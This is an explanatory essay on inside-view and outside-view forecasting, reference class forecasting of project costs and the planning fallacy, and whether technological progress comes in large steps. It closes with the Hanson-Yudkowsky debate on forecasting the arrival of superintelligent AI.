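# Outside-view and inside-view forecasting of transformative technologies, and whether technological progress comes in large steps

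## What are the inside view, the outside view and lumpy progress?

A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details and causal workings of the case at hand, while one who takes the outside view works from the recorded outcomes of a class of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s for fairly ordinary problems, such as predicting how long a project will take or how many copies a book will sell. Others have since applied it to transformative technologies, which would affect society or economic growth about as much as farming or industry did. These forecasts also depend on how lumpy technological progress is, meaning whether most of it comes from a few large advances or from many small ones.

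Kahneman came to the distinction through a mistake of his own. He had persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write it. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

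He then asked Fox how much longer other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had needed from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how his own team compared, Fox rated it a little below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own estimate, which fell within the same optimistic range as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country. The ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

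The match between "seven to ten years" and the actual eight is the weakest evidence in the story. Kahneman calls it a fluke that should not count in the method's favour, and Fox's figures were only his own recollections. It is more telling that the most cautious member of the team allowed two and a half years, when no team Fox could remember had finished in under seven.

### Singular and distributional information

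A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. For Kahneman's team, it was the other groups that had tried to write a curriculum from scratch. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in that class, and the base rate for giving up was 40%. Kahneman advises forecasters to start with what they would predict if they knew only the reference class, then adjust for what they know about the particular case.

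Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the idea in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency, though the usual citation is a 1979 journal article with the same title. They separated singular information, which concerns the case itself, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. They wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the term "inside view" and complained that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

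Kahneman and Tversky give a partly arithmetical explanation of why attention to detail can make a forecast worse. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds and so on. Suppose there are twenty such hazards, each independent and with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all twenty is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so a builder who plans for none of them because each is unlikely will be late nearly two times in three. Adding some slack seldom fixes this, because the padded estimate tends to stay close to the original. A forecaster taking the outside view instead looks up how long such projects usually take, a figure that already includes the delays.

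*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, the formal version of the outside view, in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky kept more of the inside view than this summary suggests. In their worked example an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The expert also believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. They convert this into a rough correlation between prediction and outcome, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and shrink the expert's distance from the average by that factor:

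4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An expert whose predictions were no better than chance would end up at 4,000, the pure outside view, while one who predicted perfectly would keep his estimate of 12,000. The weight the details deserve therefore depends on how well people can predict that kind of outcome, which a forecaster can sometimes learn from past predictions.

Kahneman and Tversky saw two difficulties that apply to new technology. First, a forecaster who follows the procedure will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond anything previously observed. They thought this was acceptable in most situations, because a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. Second, they thought some problems were "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information available, such as predicting the demand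 for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He bases his case for the method on railways, roads and bridges, where decades of forecasts can be checked against results.

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people also use the terms to contrast relying on one's own reasoning with taking account of other people's opinions, or a first-person perspective with a third-person one. Neither contrast involves a reference class, so the evidence about reference classes does not apply to either.

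### Growth rate and doubling time

Forecasters of technologies and economies often have data on a single growing quantity instead of a list of finished projects. Extending that quantity's past trend is similar to taking the outside view, with the earlier years serving as the reference class.

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage, called its growth rate, every year. An economy that produces 100 units and grows at 7% a year will produce 107 the next year, about 197 after ten years, 387 after twenty and 761 after thirty. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is about ten years however large it has become. For a yearly growth rate *r*, written as a fraction, the exact doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), which is 10.2 here. Marginal Revolution University's *The Rule of 70* gives an approximation that is good enough for most purposes, which is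 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

Doubling times make it easy to compare periods of very slow growth with periods of fast growth. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. This means annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%. The economist Robin Hanson has based a forecast for the world economy on similar drops in doubling time.

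### Three meanings of sudden progress

People who call progress sudden may mean that some measure leapt upwards, or that it began to climb faster and kept doing so. They may also mean that a handful of advances did most of the work. It is possible to have any one of these without the other two. Imagine a machine whose score starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year, usually through a hundred small improvements of equal size. Here are three invented versions of its next century:

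| | Year 49 | Year 50 | Year 51 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 490 | 610 | 620 | 1,110 |
| Change in growth rate | 490 | 500 | 530 | 2,000 |
| Concentration of value | 490 | 500 | 510 | 1,000 |

With the jump in level, one advance in year 50 adds 110 points on top of the usual 10, and then the old pace resumes. AI Impacts calls such an event a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the old rate. The 120 points gained in year 50 are twelve years' worth, but only one year passed, so the machine is eleven years ahead of its trend. The single advance still supplied only about a tenth of the century's total progress. By the same method, the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all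 at once does not count as a discontinuity (AI Impacts, 2019).

With the change in growth rate, the pace triples after year 50. (The example adds points rather than percentages to keep the sums simple.) No single year brings more than three years' worth of old progress, well below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Yet by year 100 the machine has reached the score that the old trend would have reached in year 200. Although this gain can't be traced to a single day, the lasting effect is far larger than that of the jump.

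The third version is a perfectly straight line, but 8 of each year's 10 points come from one large advance and the other 2 from a hundred small ones. About one advance in a hundred therefore accounts for 80% of the progress. This concentration is what lumpiness means, and a chart of the score would not show it. A single great invention that took decades to spread could produce an equally smooth line.

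Jumps and changes in the rate of progress are harder to tell apart in real data. A forecaster who sees the score reach 610 in year 50 cannot tell whether this is a one-off or the first year of a much faster trend. AI Impacts therefore redraws its trend lines as data come in, and may end up counting several surprisingly fast years as a new, faster period of growth. The two kinds of change also seem to occur together. Of 38 historical trends that AI Impacts examined, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. This is suggestive, but AI Impacts chose the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and it describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

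In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) relies on the distinction between lumpy value and a changing growth rate. He holds that innovation is smooth on the largest scales because it consists of many small and fairly independent pieces. But he thinks nearly all increases in the rate of innovation came in four huge lumps, the latest of which was industry. If he is right, a forecaster could correctly expect no single invention to matter much and still badly misjudge future growth by extrapolating today's rate.

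A feedback loop could also speed up progress without a single large step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) discusses the possibility that each improvement in AI makes the next one come a little faster. This would not strictly be a discontinuity, but if growth became fast enough soon enough, it might seem like one to people living through it.

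### Why the two questions belong together

How far a forecaster can trust a trend depends on the size of its steps. Hanson gave a numerical example in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Suppose a technology is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in one lump, with the same chance every year, that chance is 1 in 200 next year too, which may be high enough to justify preparing now. If it will arrive through many small pieces of work, the pieces that finish early roughly offset those that finish late, and the whole takes perhaps 10% more or less time than expected.

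A simple model gives both of his figures. It assumes that the technology requires *n* breakthroughs in sequence, each with the same constant chance per year, and that the expected total is 200 years. The standard deviation of the arrival date, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average, is then 200/√*n* years, which is 200 years for one breakthrough, 100 for four and 20 for a hundred. The chance that the technology arrives within the first century is 39% with one breakthrough, 14% with four and less than one in a hundred million with a hundred.

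The number of steps also affects how much warning observers get. Someone who has seen thirty of a hundred steps completed has some idea of how much is left, but if everything depends on one step, the year before it looks like any other year.

The model assumes that the steps are independent and that the forecaster has the average wait right. If something speeds up research in general, all hundred waits shrink together and the errors no longer cancel. So when progress is smooth, the luck of individual inventions has little effect on a trend forecast, but a change in the growth rate can still make it wrong.

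Jumps sometimes come with warning. The first intercontinental missiles, in 1957, were hundreds of years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has to fly at about 7,000 knots to get that far, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had the range. AI Impacts argues that anyone could have predicted this jump by watching a different measure, the speed of rockets, which was rising faster than the speed of aircraft.

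Much of the interest in lumpiness comes from its consequences for AI. AI Impacts reasons that if advanced AI arrives through a large discontinuity, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted and to bring large shifts in power. In that case, researchers would do better to study how to prepare, or what might serve as a warning, than to estimate when current trends will reach human ability.

Forecasters can also take the outside view on how lumpy progress will be. AI Impacts collected its historical cases so that the frequency of past jumps could serve as a baseline for AI. Hanson proposes looking at how lumpy innovation has been in general, and then in computer science and AI in particular. Anyone who expects AI to depart from that record needs an inside-view argument about how intelligence works or how people build it that is strong enough to outweigh the baseline.

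## How well do forecasts from reference classes work where they have been tested?

Most of the evidence for the outside view comes from students' assignments and public construction. People in both settings tend to finish later, or spend more, than they predicted. Figures from past cases can correct much of this bias, the average miss in one direction. They have a much weaker record of reducing scatter, the spread of individual misses around that average, and do less to show which students or road projects will miss their forecasts badly.

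### People predicting their own work

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies of university students. In the first, 37 students at the University of Waterloo predicted when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 met their best estimate, and only about half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

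Students who expected to take longer than their classmates still generally did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77), so the main error was that students as a group predicted dates that were too early. In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned what might go wrong this time.

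The fourth study comes closest to testing the outside view. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students an hour-long computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. One group only predicted a finish date. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

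| | No recall | Recall only | Recall linked to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Students who wrote down that they usually finish about a day before the deadline still predicted their finishing times as optimistically as students who had recalled nothing. When students linked their past experience to the task at hand, the bias disappeared, but the typical error stayed the same size because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early.

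A pure outside view would have done even worse. The students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, and their deadlines were about ten and a half days away on average. A forecast based only on that habit would have been about nine days, but the students took under seven. The forecast would have been roughly two and a half days too long, an error about twice the size of the optimistic bias in the group that recalled nothing. Observers in the fifth study, who predicted when somebody else would finish, relied more on past experience and also tended to predict dates that were too late.

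Later work gives the method somewhat more support. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), a dissertation that Buehler supervised, tested reference class forecasting for personal projects in four studies with 1,425 participants and found less optimistic bias in three of them. In the first study, students who recalled how late they had finished past projects relative to their own *predictions* expected to finish 1.2 days before the deadline, compared with 2.1 days in the control group. Students who recalled their finishing times relative to *deadlines* expected to finish 1.7 days before, which was not reliably different from the control group. Among the 114 students who later reported a usable finishing date, the gap between prediction and outcome was also smaller for those who had recalled their past predictions, but the difference could have been due to chance.

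Memory is a weak source for a reference class. When Friesdorf repeated the study with American adults recruited online, those who recalled their past predictions said they had finished an average of 0.8 days earlier than predicted. Such memories, accurate or not, would give a forecaster no reason to add time. However, in a thesis on time estimates, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of the same task predicted its duration more accurately.

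### From past overruns to a budget

Reference class forecasting in construction uses records of past projects instead of memory. Flyvbjerg illustrates its three steps with a new motorway that its planners expect to cost £100 million.

The planners first need a class of finished projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, working for the UK Department for Transport, grouped motorways with other road schemes because statistical tests suggested similar risks of overrun. They had data on 172 completed roads. The planners then calculate each project's overrun, which is its actual cost minus its estimated cost, divided by its estimated cost, with inflation removed. In this class, 40% of roads overran by no more than 10%, and 80% overran by no more than 32%.

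The third step places the motorway in that distribution. If the planners want an 80% chance of staying within budget, they need an allowance that would have covered 80% of the past roads:

£100 million × (1 + 0.32) = £132 million.

The added 32% is called the uplift. A planner who wants more certainty reads a larger uplift from the same distribution, and a railway needs more than a road. For an initial estimate of £100 million, Flyvbjerg's uplifts give these budgets:

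| Chance of staying within budget | Road | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £115 million | £140 million |
| 80% | £132 million | £157 million |
| 90% | £145 million | £168 million |

The calculation uses only the motorway's type and its original estimate. The uplift corrects for the usual overrun, but every road gets the same percentage, so it cannot show which road will overrun most. The 80% chance of staying within budget also holds only if the new estimate resembles the old ones. In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the railway uplifts to a proposed Edinburgh tram line with a base estimate of £255 million. This gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoters had budgeted about £320 million. Arup thought even the higher figures might be low, because planning for the tram was at an earlier stage than the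 uplifts were designed for.

### Results from completed projects

The UK made reference class forecasting mandatory for major public projects in 2003, which created something close to a field test. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 107 large transport projects approved after that year and completed before 2019. Of these, 39 were British and used reference class forecasting, while 68 were American and used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a project's cost many times with different random values for its uncertain parts. The British projects overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 earlier projects in a 2002 review for the Treasury.

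That fall is less impressive than it looks. None of Park's projects predates the mandate, so the "before" figure comes from the earlier review, which covered large public procurement in general. Of Park's 39 British projects, 35 were roads, the type with the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's data. Park also measured overruns against the approved budget, including contingency, and a larger budget is harder to exceed even if people are no better at estimating costs.

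The comparison with the US avoids some of these problems because it covers the same years. The British budgets were set so that half of projects would stay within them, and 62% did. The American budgets were set so that 70% would, but only 53% did. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the 70% standard, the average British project came in 4.7% under budget and the average American one 7.7% over. For roads alone, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

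Individual British projects remained hard to predict, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. The standard deviation was about 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. Park's data leave out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete, when much of the increase happens.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting did best on both cost and time. *Reference class forecasting*, a critical review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues accepted in October 2025, reports that this test used data from one construction project. The test included four reference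 classes, from construction in general down to office finishing works, and reference class forecasting did best only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

Cantarelli and colleagues examined 61 papers and judged the evidence generally favourable, but several results went against the method or limited its value:

- Themsen followed a multibillion-kroner public project in Denmark and found no improvement in its cost estimates. He put this down to the competing interests of the people who produced them.
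- Fridgeirsson saw no urgent reason for Iceland's road authority to switch after examining 110 projects, because its existing method was already fairly accurate.
- Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan looked at 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasts would have stopped some loss-making dams, but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the economic performance of the dams overall.
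- Bayram and Al-Jibouri, with data on 420 public buildings in Turkey, found that the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage. Once detailed estimates existed, other statistical methods that started from those estimates did better.

The Turkish result fits Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, which gives the details of a case more weight when they predict the outcome better. We would expect the hydropower result from a method that corrects bias but not scatter, because a uniform uplift makes all dams look worse, including the good ones.

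### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Cost overruns have at least two causes, which project accounts can't distinguish. Planners may be sincerely too optimistic, or they may deliberately underestimate costs to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and crude models cannot be the main explanation, because they should lead to overestimates as well as underestimates, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. Average overruns were 20% for roads and 45% for railways, with no improvement over 70 years of records.

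The student experiments show that people can be overoptimistic without lying, since the students had no obvious reason to lie. In their second study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check how accurate their predictions were, and told others only that the study was about students' activities. Both groups were equally overoptimistic. On average, the students were about 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic work, but they met 37% of them.

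A city competing for national rail funds does have something to gain from understating costs, and Flyvbjerg expects better forecasting to help little in such cases unless auditors check the figures and promoters are penalized for their errors. Kahneman was more hopeful. He told Park that the method could also curb deliberate understatement, because it relies directly on past outcomes, provided that independent agencies carry out the check. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman. But the Treasury had tied funding to the adjustments, so the mandate changed incentives as well as the forecasting method, and its results cannot settle the disagreement.

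A sponsor who knows that officials will add 40% can also submit a lower figure, a risk that Cantarelli and colleagues find in several papers. The larger overrun against that figure would eventually enter the records and raise later uplifts, giving the next sponsor a reason to go lower still. Love and others doubt that either kind of bias is the main problem, and attribute most overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting. If they are right, the uplift still describes past overruns correctly but does not address their causes.

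### Forecasting tournaments and language models

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested forecasters on a much wider range of questions, such as whether a government will fall by a given date. His Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters earned Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

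*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a training course of under an hour that taught some of these forecasters to look for comparison classes. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The course also taught other techniques, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to base rates. Still, forecasts tended to be more accurate when the forecaster reported using a comparison class. Most of the questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out.

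Tetlock later helped test whether language models benefit from similar advice. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions about events up to the end of December 2024, and compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variants. The average Brier score improved by 0.011 when the prompt told models to start from the historical frequency of similar events, and by 0.014 when it asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. These gains were among the largest from any prompt, and typical scores were about 0.21 to 0.23.

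Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, but it did not account for the repeated use of the same questions and models. Prompting models to consider several reference classes improved the score by only 0.004, and prompting them to use Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability on evidence) made it worse by 0.030. In a second study that added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, no combination of prompts reliably helped.

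All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The base-rate prompts also supplied no data, so the models had to produce a frequency from what they had learned in training. This is more like asking a student to recall past assignments than giving a planner the records of 172 roads.

### What the successes have in common

Reference classes have worked best where there were many finished cases, measured in the same way, and where few people would dispute which cases were similar. Most of these forecasts could also be checked fairly soon. Students learned within weeks how accurate their predictions were, and tournament forecasters usually learned within a year. Construction forecasts took much longer to check. Park could not evaluate a 2003 policy until projects were finished, and the study appeared in 2021. Planners could work with this delay because they had decades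 of earlier projects to draw on.

A technology that nobody has built has no finished cases, and it is disputed whether other events can serve as its reference class. Forecasts of its arrival may extend decades ahead, far beyond the range of the tournaments, and the forecaster may see only one outcome. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% budget for investors with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but when the forecast is for a single unprecedented event, there are no other forecasts to offset an error.

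The planning fallacy concerns people predicting their own work, so it does not necessarily apply to all technology forecasts. An engineer who promises a working machine in five years is much like the thesis students. Someone forecasting the field from outside is closer to the observers in Buehler's fifth study, who predicted dates that were too late.

Cantarelli and colleagues note that there may be too few nuclear plants for reliable statistics. No fusion plant has been completed, so Brown, Lux and Cowan recommend a reference class of other projects that are about as novel and complex. Choosing that class still requires judging how novel and complex a fusion plant is, which takes knowledge of how it would work.

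## Can an event without precedent be placed in a reference class?

The difficulty with the fusion plant is an example of the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, so the same event can have several probabilities. Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone applied reference classes to construction costs. Hans Reichenbach described it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces.

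The philosopher Alan Hájek used the example of an insurer who wants to know whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 70% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but only 20% of people with tuberculosis do. Records of fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis seem a better guide than either figure, but the insurer may have only a handful. If the insurer keeps adding details, such as Smith's occupation, diet and family history, the class shrinks until he is its only member, and his outcome is what the insurer wanted to predict. Reichenbach saw no formal solution when two classes conflict, and advised collecting more data on their overlap, which is impossible for an event that has never happened.

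Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, distinguishes two problems. The first is what Smith's probability really is, and he thinks this problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. Smith's chance is 70% given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and 20% given that he has tuberculosis, and these figures do not contradict each other. Hájek concedes that the insurer still faces the second problem of deciding which figure to act on.

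Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem at all. For him a probability is the output of a prediction method, and a good method is calibrated, which means that its predictions add up to the number of events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = number of the *n* events that happen.

The right reference class depends on which group of cases the forecaster cares about. Suppose 50 of 100 patients carry a dangerous gene. One doctor estimates a 50% risk of illness for every patient, while another estimates 80% for carriers and 20% for the rest. Both predict 50 illnesses (50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50), and if 40 carriers and 10 others fall ill, both are calibrated across all 100 patients. A hospital planning how many beds to provide can use either doctor's estimates, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate on carriers needs the second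 doctor's, because only those are calibrated among carriers.

This works well for hospitals, but the first machine superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is the only member of its group. Höltgen grants that calibration can't be expected when someone faces only a few grave decisions, although a method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. Anyone who wants a reference class for superintelligence has to defend the choice in some other way.

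### A class made to order

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began arguing about this on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He thought that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that there was no good way to predict when AI would arrive.

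Hanson then proposed treating predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class. A forecaster would collect past cases in which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, then count how many of the events happened and how long they took. Other characteristics of the predictions could go into a multiple regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same.

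Yudkowsky (2005), replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, called this class biased from the start, because Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. The class also had no existing list of members, so someone would have to decide what counted as an instance, and would more easily remember the failures or the successes depending on which conclusion they favoured. Yudkowsky reserved the term "outside view" for cases where a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. Yudkowsky thought the method had worked for Kahneman's curriculum because the reference class was obvious.

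He declined to say what makes a class obvious, since a list of criteria would only give people more to argue about. But people can overlook even an obvious class, as Kahneman's team did for a year. Hanson made a similar point by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo on the habit of treating every problem as unique. A forecaster's feeling that a case is unique is therefore poor evidence that it is.

Hanson also argued that anyone can do statistics on any set of cases, and that leaving cases out causes bias only if the analyst does so because of how those cases would change the answer. He thought even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. But the research on such formulas mostly concerns repeated judgements, such as medical diagnoses, where researchers could count the outcomes.

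The regression is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Hanson made it sound. It treats whether a prediction concerned technology as a variable and estimates how much that matters, so this no longer has to decide whether the prediction belongs in the class. But somebody still has to choose the variables, and a few dozen cases can support only a few of them. Somebody also has to collect the cases, and in a 2009 discussion, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, people were still proposing that somebody assemble a dataset and test rules of thumb against it.

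### Is death like sleep or like a candle?

The argument resumed in June 2008, after Hanson used past changes in economic growth to forecast another. He set out the same idea in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a blog post he warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, because inside views let experts show off what they know.

Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, a character named Plato argues that sleep and waking each come from the other, so life and death must too. When Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different things, Plato answers that every manager of a late software project also insists that his project is different. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and does not relight. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with the cyclical processes.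 Neither can persuade the other, because nothing they could observe would settle which resemblance matters.

The dialogue divides forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows. An inside view can be very accurate when the parts are well understood, which is how engineers could design a craft to land on the Moon although nobody had done it before. The outside view does better when many people have done the same task and the details are hard to foresee, as with writing textbooks. Phaecrinon expects neither method to do well when a process is both poorly understood and unlike anything else. He still prefers to reason about how such a process works, because a disagreement about a mechanism can at least be tested. Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with Plato's reasonable objection that a method that makes disputes easier to conduct may still produce worse forecasts.

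In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson denied that he had offered the only outside view, or one that overruled every inside view. He considered inside and outside views roughly equal in value. He granted that uncertainty makes an outside view less useful, because analysts can disagree about which cases, variables and statistical model to use. But he argued that it also makes an inside view harder to construct, because analysts must choose which few factors to include and guess at their values. He saw no general rule that inside views gain the advantage as uncertainty grows.

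Neither of them had evidence on which method deteriorates faster. Yudkowsky later predicted that outside views would do steadily worse against inside views as the new case became less like the old ones. He also saw that hindsight could bias a historical test, because supporters of inside views could pick the one visionary who turned out to be right, and supporters of outside views could pick a reference class that would have given the right answer. He wanted both sides to write down what they expected before anyone looked at the history.

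### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky named his approach the "weak inside view" in November 2008, during the debate that he and Hanson later published as a book. The approach uses causes to predict the direction of a change, without trying to predict its size or timing. Its main rule is that a forecaster should not extend a trend past a change in the trend's causes.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. He was willing to extend this trend from 2008 to 2015 because the same sort of engineers would be designing the chips. But suppose that minds running a million times faster than human brains took over the work. In ten years they could do ten million years of thinking, yet the old trend would still give only a hundredfold improvement, or six to seven doublings. Yudkowsky thought progress would obviously have to speed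 up. He would not say that the doubling time would halve, or even that growth would stay exponential, because computing power might rise quickly to the limits of physics and stop.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976. Suppose that unemployment has been lower in years of high inflation. A government that raises inflation to create jobs may fail, because workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages. The old figures were correct, but they depended on expectations that the policy changed. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which should stay the same when policy changes, and use those to calculate how behaviour would change. Economists can still produce numbers this way, but Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough to do the same for AI.

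One reader of his post made the strong objection that computers were already doing a growing share of chip design, yet the doubling time had not fallen, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. Few people had foreseen that the two effects would roughly cancel. Someone reasoning from causes in, say, 1970 could have predicted an acceleration that never came. The millionfold increase in thinking speed in Yudkowsky's example is a far larger change and harder to cancel, but the objection shows that even the direction of a change can be hard to predict.

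Another reader complained that a forecast with no date can never be wrong. If someone predicts that people will upload their minds to computers and it hasn't happened by 2060, they can still say it will happen later. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem but did not think it justified inventing a date.

The speed of individual processors gives a partial test of his approach. It rose for decades and then stalled in about 2004, because smaller transistors leaked too much current and produced too much heat. Robert Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out one kind of leakage in 1974. The 1999 edition of the chip industry's technology roadmap warned of a possible barrier by 2005, and the 2001 edition said it could come as early as 2003. Yet the roadmap's figures for processor speed, which were targets as much as forecasts, stayed far too high until 2007, when the roadmap cut expected long-run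 growth from about 17% a year to 8%. A researcher who later went through these documents found many warnings that progress might stall but no prediction that it would. Because engineers understood the causes, they knew where and roughly when to expect trouble, which they could not have learned from the trend alone, but they still could not tell whether somebody would find a way round it.

It is less clear that the rule against extending trends counts against Hanson. His pattern already spans large changes in causes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and he was extrapolating the sequence of changes itself. He had also asked in his post whether the causes of the earlier transitions were still at work. Yudkowsky had compared Hanson's forecast to Plato's, but Hanson held it with fairly modest confidence. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence broke,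 Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Reference class tennis

By 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong called taw had proposed a third class, beliefs in the coming of a new world. Taw argued that such beliefs had a success rate of zero, so readers should dismiss the "singularity", a sudden transformation by superhuman AI. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with a different one. He offered a class of his own to show how easy this was, and the three classes lead to incompatible forecasts.

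| Reference class | Members | Forecast for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A great many, all supposedly mistaken | Nothing of the kind happens |
| Transitions to faster growth | About four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy speeds up until it doubles in weeks |
| New ways of producing complex designs | Two: the origin of life, and human design as opposed to evolution | A break so great that old trends are no guide, with no date or growth rate |

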